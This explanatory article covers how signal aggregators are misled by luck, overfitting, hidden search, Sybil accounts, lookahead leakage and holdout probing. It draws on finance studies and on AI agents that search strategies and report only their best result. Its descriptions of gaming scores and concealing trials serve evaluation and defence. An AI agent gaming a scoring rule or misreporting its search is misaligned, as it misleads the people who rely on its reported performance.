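# Overfitting and Gaming When Combining Signals from Many Model Contributors

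## How the best of many contributors can look skilled by luck

Signal aggregation is a way of forecasting that combines predictions from many contributors, who may be people, statistical models or AI agents. An aggregator keeps a score for each contributor and combines the predictions of those it trusts. The practice is well established in quantitative finance, where firms such as the hedge fund Numerai trade on a blend of stock predictions from outsiders.

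A contributor can score well without being skilled. It may overfit its predictions to chance patterns in past data, or game the scoring rule by shaping its predictions to the rule instead of to the outcomes. In a large pool, some contributors will also score well by luck, even if no one has done anything wrong.

### From submission to payment

Suppose 1,000 AI agents each send an aggregator a ranking of the same 500 stocks, from best prospect to worst, on the last day of every month. Each ranking is a signal, meaning a prediction in a form that the aggregator can score and combine. A month later, the aggregator uses the stocks' actual returns to calculate what each ranking would have earned in a simple portfolio that bought the top 50 stocks and bet against the bottom 50. Over time, this gives each agent a series of monthly returns. The aggregator selects the agents whose returns look good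 enough, trades on a weighted average of their rankings, and pays them. If an unskilled agent's returns look good enough, the aggregator will select it, trade on its rankings and pay it too.

The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government bill pays) divided by the standard deviation of returns. An agent whose portfolio averages 0.5% a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 2.9%, has a monthly ratio of 0.17. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of about 0.6.

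A new agent has no history in the pool, so its developer will probably offer a backtest, a simulation of what its rankings would have earned in the past. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes in-sample performance, measured on the data the developer used to design the signal, from out-of-sample performance, measured on data that played no part in the design. Others must trust the developer that the out-of-sample data had no influence, because a developer who sets aside the last three years of prices has usually seen those years anyway. A live record avoids this problem because the agent submits each ranking before the outcome exists.

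A trial is one evaluation of one candidate signal on the data used for selection, whether or not anyone reports it. A developer who tests 12 ways of measuring a stock's momentum, each with five holding periods, has run 60 trials before submitting anything.

### Ten months of coin flips

Suppose that 1,024 contributors each flip a fair coin every month to predict whether the market will rise or fall. After one month, about 512 will have been right. After two months, about 256 will have been right both times, and the number keeps halving. After ten months, the expected number of perfect records is 1,024 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one, and the chance that at least one contributor is perfect is about 63%. On average, 11 contributors will have at least nine correct calls out of ten, and 56 will have at least eight.

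The example is common in teaching on the subject. *Week 10*, a set of course materials on backtesting, uses analysts as the contributors. The firm promotes those with perfect records and features them in pitch decks just before their luck runs out, although each still has an even chance of being right in month eleven. In *The Superinvestors of Graham-And-Doddsville*, the investor Warren Buffett imagined a national contest in which 225 million Americans called coin flips. After ten mornings, about 220,000 of them would have called every flip correctly.

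Ten correct calls would be impressive from a contributor the aggregator had singled out in advance, because a coin-flipper gets all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. But the perfect contributor in this pool is certain to be unskilled, since nobody in it has any skill. The one in 1,024 figure is a p-value, the probability that a contributor with no skill would produce so good a record. Calculating the probability that a contributor with such a record has no skill also requires knowing how common skill is. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists confusing these two probabilities among five recurring errors in the way investors judge track records.

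Combining the best contributors can make luck look even more like skill. Slides by the finance professor Campbell Harvey (2015) include a demonstration from the research arm of AHL, an investment firm. It takes 200 random return series whose true average is zero and combines the ten best with equal weights. The combination has a t-statistic of 4.5. A t-statistic is an average divided by its standard error, and 2 is the customary threshold for significance. The combination scores so high because the selected series all have lucky averages, which averaging preserves, while much of their month-to-month noise cancels out. The same effect flatters the past performance of a blend that an aggregator builds from its best past contributors.

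### Luck, hidden search and exploitation

When there are many contributors, some who are only flipping coins can look skilled by luck. Asking them to disclose more would not help, because they have concealed nothing. A live record is not enough by itself either, because the coin-flippers could have made all their calls live. But the aggregator knows how many contributors there are, and it can demand more evidence as that number grows. If one unskilled strategy has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of N such independent strategies passes is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 40% for ten strategies (Harvey and Liu, 2015). Their paper, *Backtesting*, also converts the correction into a discount on the Sharpe ratio. A ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008 if the strategy is the only one tested, but 0.15 if it is the best of 200. The ratio is therefore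 discounted to 0.32, which would give a lone strategy the same p-value. The deflated Sharpe ratio uses a related quantity, the score that the best of N unskilled candidates reaches on average.

The same selection can happen within a single contributor, who tries many models and submits only the best. This is hidden search, because the aggregator cannot see how many models were tried. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random, about four years' worth, so there was no pattern to find. They then looked for the best monthly trading rule by trying 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard significance test gave a probability of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero.

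AI agents make such searches easy. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had a language model compose stock-trading strategies and recorded all 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the 2017–2021 data used for the search and 0.18 over the following four years. An aggregator that received only this strategy would have seen one contributor with one excellent backtest. Correcting for the number of contributors would not have caught the problem, because the correction needed to account for all 102 trials.

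The developer may not know how many tests were run either. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, points out that the classical corrections for repeated testing assume this number is known, but a modern machine-learning search adapts as it runs and often leaves the number implicit. The remedies are therefore to keep a trial ledger, which is a complete record made automatically during the search, or to accept only the live record as evidence, because searching through old prices cannot fit a signal to months that have not happened yet.

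Bailey and colleagues call the failure to report trials a kind of fraud, but they think most analysts who do it sincerely believe their results. A contributor can therefore mislead an aggregator in good faith, so a declaration of honesty is weak evidence that the results are sound. They also suspect that strategies that beat the market by a wide margin in backtests often combine a valid insight with some overfitting. If so, the aggregator has to judge how much of a strategy's performance comes from overfitting.

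Contributors can also exploit this effect deliberately, against the rules of the pool. Bailey and colleagues describe an old swindle in which a manager e-mails a market forecast to a long list of investors, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the manager drops those who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, a list of 1,024 names leaves one investor who has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. This method guarantees a perfect record, which was only likely with honest coin-flippers.

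In the pool of AI agents, one developer could do this by opening 1,024 accounts and entering every possible sequence of calls. Accounts that pose as separate contributors in this way are called Sybil accounts. Neither remedy for hidden search works against them. The live record is genuine because every forecast comes before its outcome, and each account can show a truthful ledger with a single trial in it. Requiring a better record when the pool is larger helps somewhat, but the developer need only double the number of accounts to get one more month of perfect calls.

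Bailey and colleagues advise investors to demand a run of successes so long that faking it would be unprofitable. Faking twenty in a row, for example, would take more than a million names. They add that a run long enough to deter someone with no skill may still be too short to deter a mediocre manager who uses the trick to look better. An aggregator can also make each account more expensive by requiring a stake, which the contributor loses if the signal does badly. Or it can pay only for what a signal adds to the combination, so that near-copies earn little.

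### Why the evidence comes from finance

Any pool of forecasters is open to these problems, but finance has documented them best. Market forecasts can be checked daily or monthly, and the records are long. The US stock-market series in *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* has about 1,128 monthly returns, or 94 years. Because money is at stake, contributors have a reason to search hard and to game the score, and investors have a reason to check for both. Harvey and Liu cite at least 316 variables that researchers have tested as explanations of why some stocks return more than others. They report that investors commonly halve backtested Sharpe ratios, but consider the flat 50% cut a serious mistake because very high ratios deserve a smaller cut and marginal ones a much larger one. Gencay argues that the same problem arises with any agent that searches for solutions and reports its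 own best result, and uses trading as the case study because the tools to correct for it already exist there.

Finance differs from typical forecasting problems, however, because its signals are extremely weak. *The Limits of Complexity* (2026), which tests neural networks on investor-flow data, reports returns with an average of 0.028% and a standard deviation of 3.49%, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.8%. It puts the equivalent figure for image classification near 100%. Financial conditions also change, partly because traders act on the patterns they find, which moves prices and makes the patterns fade. AQR's *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different* contrasts this with image recognition, where cats do not change once an algorithm can identify them.

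*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) disputes how weak the signals are. It argues that much of the apparent unpredictability of returns arises because a model trained on a finite sample fits worse than the best possible model would, and it derives a lower bound on that gap. If this is right, there is more skill to find in markets than measured performance suggests, but an aggregator still has only finite samples with which to find it.

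### How many years a record needs

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far an estimated Sharpe ratio (SR) is likely to stray from the true one. In the form that Bailey and colleagues use, for independent and normally distributed returns observed q times a year over y years,

standard error of the annual ratio ≈ √[(1 + SR²/2q) / y].

When the true ratio is zero, the standard error is 1/√y, where y is the number of years observed. For a ratio of 0.6 and monthly returns, the extra term adds less than 1%, so 1/√y works as a rule of thumb. For the 94-year US market series, it gives 0.10, which matches the published standard error for the estimated ratio of 0.61.

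The t-statistic is the ratio divided by its standard error, or SR × √years. If an agent's true ratio is 0.6, its record must last (2/0.6)² years, or about eleven, for the t-statistic to reach 2, as Gencay also calculates. But estimates scatter around the true value, so after eleven years the agent has only an even chance of reaching 2. An 80% chance takes about twice as long.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
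|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

Using daily instead of monthly returns from the same record hardly helps distinguish skill from luck, because at modest ratios the number of observations per year nearly drops out of the formula. Making more independent bets does help, because it raises the annual ratio. This is why, as Gencay notes, a firm that trades thousands of times a day can demonstrate skill in months.

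A short record in a large pool is almost no evidence of skill. If none of the 1,000 agents had any skill and their results were independent, about 23 of them would still show a Sharpe ratio above 2 after one year, and one would probably show a ratio above 3. Harvey's slides plot the results of a real contest in which 28 teams ran stock portfolios for five months. The standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio over five months is about 1.5, so even if no team had any skill, we would expect four or five to show ratios above 1.5.

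The simple rule also makes some contributors look more skilled than they are, because it assumes that one month's return is unrelated to the next. Lo found that correlation between successive months can inflate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) corrects for the case in which a fixed fraction of each month's surprise carries over into the next. If that fraction is a fifth, a reported ratio of 0.6 falls to about 0.5, and the eleven years become sixteen.

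Few aggregators can wait that long, and waiting might not help in a changing market. *The Limits of Complexity* describes patterns that may last only weeks or months, so the relationship behind an agent's rankings might well disappear before its record is long enough to prove a true ratio of 0.6. Aggregators therefore choose contributors on shorter records, and often on backtests.

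## How much submitted performance survives in live use

An aggregator that has to judge a new contributor on its backtest can start with how earlier backtests compared with later results. Most of the evidence comes from two 2016 studies, one of algorithms written by users of Quantopian, a crowdsourcing platform, and the other of strategies that investment banks promoted to clients.

### 888 algorithms on Quantopian

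Quantopian, a Boston company founded in 2011, let anyone write trading algorithms in a web browser and backtest them for free. It ran contests, licensed promising algorithms for its own hedge fund, and shared the fund's profits with the algorithms' writers. Its roughly 300,000 users ran more than 12 million backtests before it closed in 2020, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Quant Trading Platform Quantopian Closes Down*.

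The company's terms of use barred its staff from reading users' code, but they could see when an author had last edited it. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) reran each algorithm on newer prices and counted everything after the last edit as out-of-sample, because the author could not have seen those prices when writing the code. Their sample was 888 algorithms with at least six months of such data. LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, notes that they had first removed duplicates, outliers and algorithms unlikely to be real strategies. The backtests began in 2010, and the out-of-sample period ran from June 2015 to February 2016.

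The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variance in the later Sharpe ratio, which corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.16. An algorithm one standard deviation above average in its backtest could therefore be expected to end up only about 0.16 standard deviations above average afterwards. For annual returns, the correlation was slightly negative. Backtests predicted risk much better. LeCompte reports that volatility in the backtest explained 67% of the variance in later volatility, and the figure for maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, was 34%. Quantopian could therefore learn a good deal from a backtest about how risky an algorithm would be, but very little about whether it would make money.

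The researchers then tried to predict the later Sharpe ratio from 58 features of each backtest. Wiecki describes feeding these into DataRobot's software, which tried many machine-learning methods. The best one, which averages many randomised decision trees, explained 17% of the variance among the fifth of the algorithms held back from training. Its most informative features included two measures of how extreme the best and worst days were, and how much backtesting the user had done. A portfolio of the ten algorithms it ranked highest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.8, against 0.7 for the ten with the best backtested ratios.

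The more backtesting a developer had done, the further performance fell short of the backtest. Users who discussed the paper on Quantopian's forum pointed out that backtests are hard to count. One had run 13 on a current contest entry but 562 in total, and almost all of this user's algorithms had grown out of earlier ones. A trial ledger that restarts with each submission would leave out most of those backtests.

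### What the Quantopian figures leave open

The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over six months is about 1.4, far larger than any plausible difference in skill between most algorithms. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them all exactly would explain only about 11% of the variance in six-month results, or 16% over nine months. The figure of 2.5% is still poor, but much of the shortfall from 100% comes from noise in the outcomes and would remain even without overfitting.

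The machine-learning result of 17% is above the ceiling implied by the same arithmetic, which is a reason for caution. Skill may have varied more than the example assumes, or the model may just have learned which kinds of strategy did well in late 2015, since the test algorithms traded in the same months as the training algorithms. Testing on later months would have distinguished these explanations. LeCompte adds that trying many methods on the same data favours whichever was luckiest, and that the study covers essentially one low-volatility bull market.

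All four authors worked for Quantopian. Their finding about backtests is easier to believe because it was bad advertising for a company that boasted of the millions of years of backtests its users had run. The machine-learning result, however, supported the company's plan to automate its choice of algorithms, and Wiecki presented it in a guest post for DataRobot. The sample also excluded algorithms edited too recently. Many of the users who wrote the algorithms were amateurs, and professionals might overfit less.

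### 215 strategies from investment banks

The professionals' backtests also overstated live performance. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez examined 215 strategies that 15 investment banks had promoted across five asset classes. According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and the median fall was 73%.

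These strategies suit the comparison because each follows fixed rules that the bank typically cannot change after launch. The launch date therefore separates the backtest from the live record, as the last edit did on Quantopian. The live records are also longer, at 4.6 years on average, but the standard error for a single strategy is still about 0.47, too large to distinguish a typical live ratio of 0.31 from zero. The median of the 215 strategies is much more reliable, though less so than if the records were independent, because many of the strategies traded in the same markets at the same time.

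The fall in the Sharpe ratio was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, since every extra rule gives the designer another setting to adjust to past prices. Suhonen and colleagues recommend that banks also show hypothetical returns under other settings, and an aggregator could ask its contributors for the same. If a small change to one setting ruins a backtest, the original setting was probably a lucky choice.

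The sample may understate how much performance falls in live use. The researchers began with a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept the unique ones with enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). If banks quickly withdrew strategies that failed, some of the worst live records would have been too short to include. Besides overfitting, market changes and competitors copying what works could also have contributed to the fall. An aggregator setting its expectations needs to know the total fall, whatever the causes.

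Suhonen and Lennkh returned to the subject in 2019 with 349 strategies from 17 banks. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for 2008–2017. The average return was only 0.80% a year, which implies a volatility of about 0.9%. Volatility this low suggests that the ratio looks so much better because it describes all the strategies held together, with most of their separate ups and downs cancelling out. Equity strategies, the kind closest to Quantopian's, had a ratio of only 0.21.

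### How Quantopian changed its contest

Quantopian's contest began in February 2015, and at first a good backtest counted towards the score. The first winner later explained on the forum that they had searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks of the backtest period and had the algorithm buy those. The algorithm did very well during the one-month contest, while the market was rising, and then performed very badly.

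Some other entrants cheated by submitting several entries that each had a "perfect backtest" and then made a different, essentially random bet during paper trading, the simulated trading on live prices that decided the rest of the score. One of the bets was likely to succeed, and that entry would then score well on both parts. Quantopian disqualified these entrants. From April it also multiplied every score by a measure of how closely the daily returns in paper trading resembled those in the backtest, so that an impossibly good backtest would lower the score. In the same update, it began to reward algorithms whose returns did not simply follow the market.

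Quantopian's *July Contest Rules Update* describes a leaderboard cluttered with algorithms that had backtested Sharpe ratios above 4, some as high as 15 or 30, but then did terribly in paper trading. The company stopped awarding points for backtest performance, though the backtest still had to show a profit and the score was multiplied by a measure of how closely paper trading resembled the backtest. Quantopian acknowledged that rankings would now jump around more, because a month of paper trading is so noisy, and said the only remedy it could see was a longer contest.

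The July rules also required every portfolio to hold both long positions, which gain when prices rise, and short positions, which gain when they fall. Within hours, users pointed out that a portfolio could pass this check while betting on a rising market with both its long and short positions. It could buy the stocks of the S&P 500 index and sell short a fund designed to move opposite to the index. Another user admitted to overfitting backtests to the limit on market exposure instead of to the Sharpe ratio.

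In the contest it ran from 2018, Quantopian set detailed limits on risk and scored entries only on returns after submission, divided by recent volatility. That made it pointless to search old prices for a high score, but luck in the months after submission still affected scores.

### How the fund ended

Quantopian's founder, John Fawcett, described the fund's history in a May 2019 company update. The first crowdsourced strategy started in April 2017, and by the end of that summer it had allocated $88 million, including borrowed money, to 14 users. Each algorithm ran its own portfolio, and for this to work, about 75% of the algorithms had to be profitable in each period.

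The bank study suggests how demanding that was. If returns are normally distributed, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31 has about a 62% chance of making money in a given year and a 56% chance in a given quarter. In November 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had lost 3% since June. Fawcett did not dispute this, and told The Financial Revolutionist that the hard part was selecting the algorithms (*Keeping up with Quantopian's John Fawcett*, 2017). From August 2018 the company treated each algorithm's positions as one signal in a combined portfolio. It expected this design to work if 51% of the algorithms were up in a given period. By May 2019 it had allocated more than $200 million this way.

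The fund stopped trading at the start of 2020. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Fawcett said it had underperformed. In February he announced that Quantopian would close the strategy, citing difficult markets in 2019 and the narrow criteria that algorithms had to meet. The contest ended in June because it no longer had a fund to supply, according to Quantopian's *Retiring the Contest* (2020). The contest had paid more than $180,000 to over 230 people, and more than 80 of its algorithms had gone into the fund. In late October the company announced, without giving a reason, that the platform would close on November 14. It had said in February that it was not making money, according to eFinancialCareers' *Howls of pain as quant site 'unexpectedly' shuts down* (2020).

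Explanations for the fund's underperformance are conjecture. A consultant who had learned quantitative trading on the platform told Bloomberg Businessweek that there was not enough skill among its users. The founder of a rival platform blamed the restrictions on how algorithms could earn their returns, and an unnamed source said many strategies could not absorb much money. Overfitting may have contributed, although by 2016 Quantopian was requiring at least six months of out-of-sample data in addition to backtests. With so many users, many algorithms could still do well over six months by luck, since an algorithm with no skill has about a 24% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1 over that period.

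### A starting estimate for a new submission

An aggregator can turn these figures into a prior, an estimate of a contributor's true Sharpe ratio before any live results arrive. Suppose a professional firm submits a signal with a backtested ratio of 1.5. Cutting this by the banks' median of 73% gives about 0.4. If the aggregator assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 around that estimate, the chance that the true ratio is above zero is about 79%. It should revise the assumed standard deviation once it has live records from its own pool.

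After a year, the signal's live ratio also turns out to be 1.5. The standard error of a one-year ratio is about 1, twice the standard deviation of the prior. Since weights go by the inverse of the square, the prior gets four times the weight of the live result:

(4 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.5) / 5 = 0.62

After a year that seemed to confirm the backtest exactly, the estimate of the true ratio has risen from 0.4 to about 0.6, and the chance that the ratio is above zero is now about 92%. The aggregator can later use the same shrinkage to help set weights.

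For an unknown amateur, the Quantopian data is the better guide. One forum user read the paper's scatter plot by eye and estimated that the out-of-sample Sharpe ratios were centred near zero. The backtests hardly predicted which algorithms would score above that centre. If the prior is centred on zero with the same spread, the same excellent year gives an estimate of only 0.3.

A percentage cut also becomes unreliable for extreme backtests. At Quantopian, a Sharpe ratio of 15 was a sign that something was wrong, yet cutting it by 73% would still leave about 4. Harvey and Liu's smaller cut for very high ratios makes sense when the aggregator knows how many trials produced them, which Quantopian did not.

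Performance submitted by AI agents may need a larger initial discount than performance from either group, because agents can run far more trials than a person. The best strategy in Gencay's search lost 89% of its Sharpe ratio out of sample, but one search is not enough to establish a typical loss.

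## Keeping future information and repeated testing out of the evaluation

A starting estimate based on a backtest depends on the backtest having used only information available at the time. If future information got in, no discount will correct the result, and statistical tests may not reveal the problem. Gencay demonstrated this with a planted oracle, a strategy that could read each stock's next-day return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on 2017–2021 data and 51.5 on the following four years. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is the estimated probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the highest ratio expected among the unskilled trials. The oracle's DSR was 1.00.

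The DSR corrects for luck in choosing among honestly computed backtests, not for the oracle's access to the next day's return. Holding back four years of data did not help either, because the oracle had the same access in those years. An aggregator therefore has to keep future information out of the evaluation before it runs any statistical test.

Gencay advises reviewers to suspect the data when they see a two-digit Sharpe ratio, but smaller leaks are harder to spot. The oracle's average daily return was about 2.2 times its daily standard deviation. A strategy that made random bets of the same volatility all year, but could see the next day's returns on five days, would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.7, which looks like ordinary skill.

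### How future information gets in

The simplest way for future information to leak into a backtest is through a wrong date. A company's earnings for the quarter ending in March may not become public until late April. If a developer dates them to March, the backtest will trade on figures that investors did not yet have. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research loop in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them. Of 138 rules for bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi, only one formally passed, and it relied on trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict.

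AI agents that search the web can pick up wrongly dated information on a much larger scale. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for 393 forecasting questions with known answers, using Google's date filter to request only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. Publishers had updated old articles, and sidebars linked to recent news. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

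The researchers then had a language model forecast 93 questions whose answers the search had turned up. They measured its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with those that leaked the most. These questions were chosen because they had a leak, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

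Better filters reduce leaks of future information but do not eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results sampled after filtering still contained later facts. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 results has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one leak, though the leak may not be relevant to its question.

The choice of what to test on can also leak future information into the evaluation. If a developer takes today's list of large companies and simulates trading them ten years ago, the simulation will leave out companies that have since gone bankrupt. Suppose 100 stocks have just crashed, and 30 go on to lose everything while the other 70 gain 30%. Buying all 100 loses 9%, but a backtest on only the survivors shows a 30% gain.

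Gencay's stock data has this flaw because it uses a current list of 453 stocks, only eight of which left the market partway through. The flaw makes the strategies look better, and they still failed, so it does not undermine Gencay's negative conclusion. But it could lead an aggregator to approve a bad strategy, so an aggregator needs data that includes delisted companies, which usually costs money.

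Forecasting questions can have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers questions that researchers write after the fact from news reports. If a company shuts down, it gets little news coverage the next year, so researchers will write few questions about it for that year, even though a forecaster working before the shutdown could have been asked many.

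### What language models remember

A language model may have read about the test period during training. Clean input data cannot prevent this leak, because the information would already be in the model. Zhang's *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), a separate audit, identified 75 papers on trading with language models that included a trading test. In 51 of them, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Fifty of those 51 did nothing to control for the model's memory of the test period.

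*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second. After the cutoff, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns 50% to 72% lower.

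The researchers also tested memory directly by asking three language models 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023, such as a stock's closing price on a given day. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93% depending on the type of question. In another test, they altered the prices, news and indicators that the agents received, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

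These tests show that the models remembered a great deal, but they do not show how much memory contributed to the fall in performance. Sharpe ratios measured over six months are very noisy. The five agents also shared a model, a set of stocks and the same two periods, so their results are far from independent. A model's general knowledge also goes out of date after its cutoff, which would lower its performance even if it had never memorised an outcome.

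Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a model's outdated knowledge can look like memorised answers in a backtest. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. They prove that no amount of ordinary backtest data can distinguish memorisation from outdated knowledge. An evaluator also needs an outside reference, such as a similar model with a different cutoff.

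Their own method tests for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, since useful background knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. To check it, they trained two copies of a model on documents that were identical except that one copy's set stated how the questions had turned out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The method detected a drop only in the copy that had seen the outcomes.

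Even a partial memory of the outcome improves a model's score a lot. If a model would give 40% without that memory to an event that then happens, its squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, three quarters of the reduction that a perfect forecast would bring.

Zhang and Stadie applied the method to current models and found one clear signature, a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, though this estimate used only 60 questions from before that date. Four models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant drop in a less sensitive comparison with models from other companies. That comparison could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so it does not rule out smaller drops in these models.

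*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on trading more directly, using twelve small models, each trained on data that ended in a different year from 2013 to 2024. The models judged whether about 61,000 news headlines were good or bad for a company's stock. Judging each headline with the model whose data ended the year before produced a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, while judging all of them with the 2024 model produced a ratio of 3.65. Both portfolios drew on the same headlines and stocks, so this comparison is much cleaner than one between 2021 and 2024. The difference is smaller than the falls in *Profit Mirage*, but these models have only 1.3 billion parameters and have probably memorized much less than GPT-4o.

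### Comparing the defences

Live submission is the strongest defence, because nobody can leak an outcome that does not exist yet. The aggregator has to record each prediction when it arrives, prevent later changes, and keep bad months in the record even when contributors want to withdraw them. Building a convincing record takes years. Only six of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit used a live or forward test.

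Testing on past data from after a model's training cutoff is faster than waiting for new data, but the available period is usually short and restarts whenever the contributor switches to a newer model. The developer has also seen the prices from that period, even if the model was not trained on them.

An aggregator can get more history by restricting agents to vetted inputs. Gencay's agents build strategies only from a registry of approved features. The next day's return is not in the registry, so a strategy cannot refer to it. This is much safer than a prompt telling the agent to avoid future data, which cannot stop the agent from using that data if the software still exposes it. However, the restriction also prevents agents from finding strategies that the registry cannot express.

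Vetting a model's inputs does not remove what it learned in training. A model that has read about 2020 may know which kinds of strategy did well that year and use that knowledge to choose its features. Gencay's list of limitations omits this possibility, but the strategies still failed, so any such help was not enough.

Obfuscating the data by removing names and dates, as Numerai does, makes it harder for a model to recognize the stock or month and recall what happened. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that this removes some of the cues for recall but leaves subtler ones. For example, a very unusual run of returns might identify March 2020. Obfuscation also prevents contributors from adding their own information, such as news about a company.

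*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute for real ignorance. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead reduce the influence of the model's memory while it writes its answer. They run the model twice, once with the financial data and once with only the stock, the date and a prompt designed to make it recall what happened. At each word, they lower the scores of the options that the second run favours. This cut the average backtested return by 67% for one of the five models they tested. Across eleven models, it modestly raised the correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 Sharpe rankings, from 0.78 to 0.85. The method requires access to the model's internal scores, which an aggregator that receives only predictions does not have.

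| Defence | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live submission | All use of future information | Luck and Sybil accounts | Years of waiting |
| Vetted inputs | Wrong dates and missing stocks, if the data is sound | Model memory | Maintaining the data, and a narrower search |
| Obfuscated data | Easy recognition of stocks and dates | Subtler recall, and errors in the data itself | Contributors cannot add outside information |
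| Models trained to a fixed date | Memory of later events | Leaks in the input data | Training a series of models, usually weaker ones |
| Holdout opened once | Fitting to the final test | Any leak that is also in the holdout | Data that cannot be used again |

### A holdout opened once

A holdout is data that the aggregator sets aside for a final test. Zhang's research loop divides each market's history into discovery data for the search, validation data for a shortlist of at most three rules, and a holdout that the system can open only once. The software writes a permanent receipt before reading the holdout, so the holdout counts as used even if the software then crashes. The thresholds, costs and number of trials are also fixed before the first result, so nobody can relax them later.

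In one campaign, the language model's thirteenth run produced a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. On Mondays and Tuesdays, the rule sold a pair of options that expired the same day, a trade that made money as long as the fund did not fall much. The rule met every requirement in discovery and validation.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
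| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Profit per trade, as % of the gap between the options' strike prices | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |

The rule still made money in the holdout and met eight of the nine requirements, but Zhang rejected it because it lost money in one half of the period. An aggregator that accepted any rule with a validation ratio above 3 would have traded it.

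The holdout does not prove that the rule was worthless. If the ratios are annual, the standard error over six months is at least 1.4, so a rule with a true ratio of 2 could still have produced 0.26. The validation ratio of 3.34 is also noisy, as it came from only 43 trades. With so little data, the holdout is useful mainly because nobody could keep trying new versions until one passed.

Zhang also describes a campaign in which every rule had failed validation. The holdout was not used, because no result could have changed the decision and using it would have wasted clean data.

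### How repeated scoring leaks a holdout

Contributors usually want feedback, and an aggregator may be tempted to score every version they submit on the same hidden data. Each score reveals a little about that data, even to a contributor who never sees it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses these scores to get a high score without any skill. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After 400 submissions, the combination would score about 57% on the hidden answers but still only 50% on new ones.

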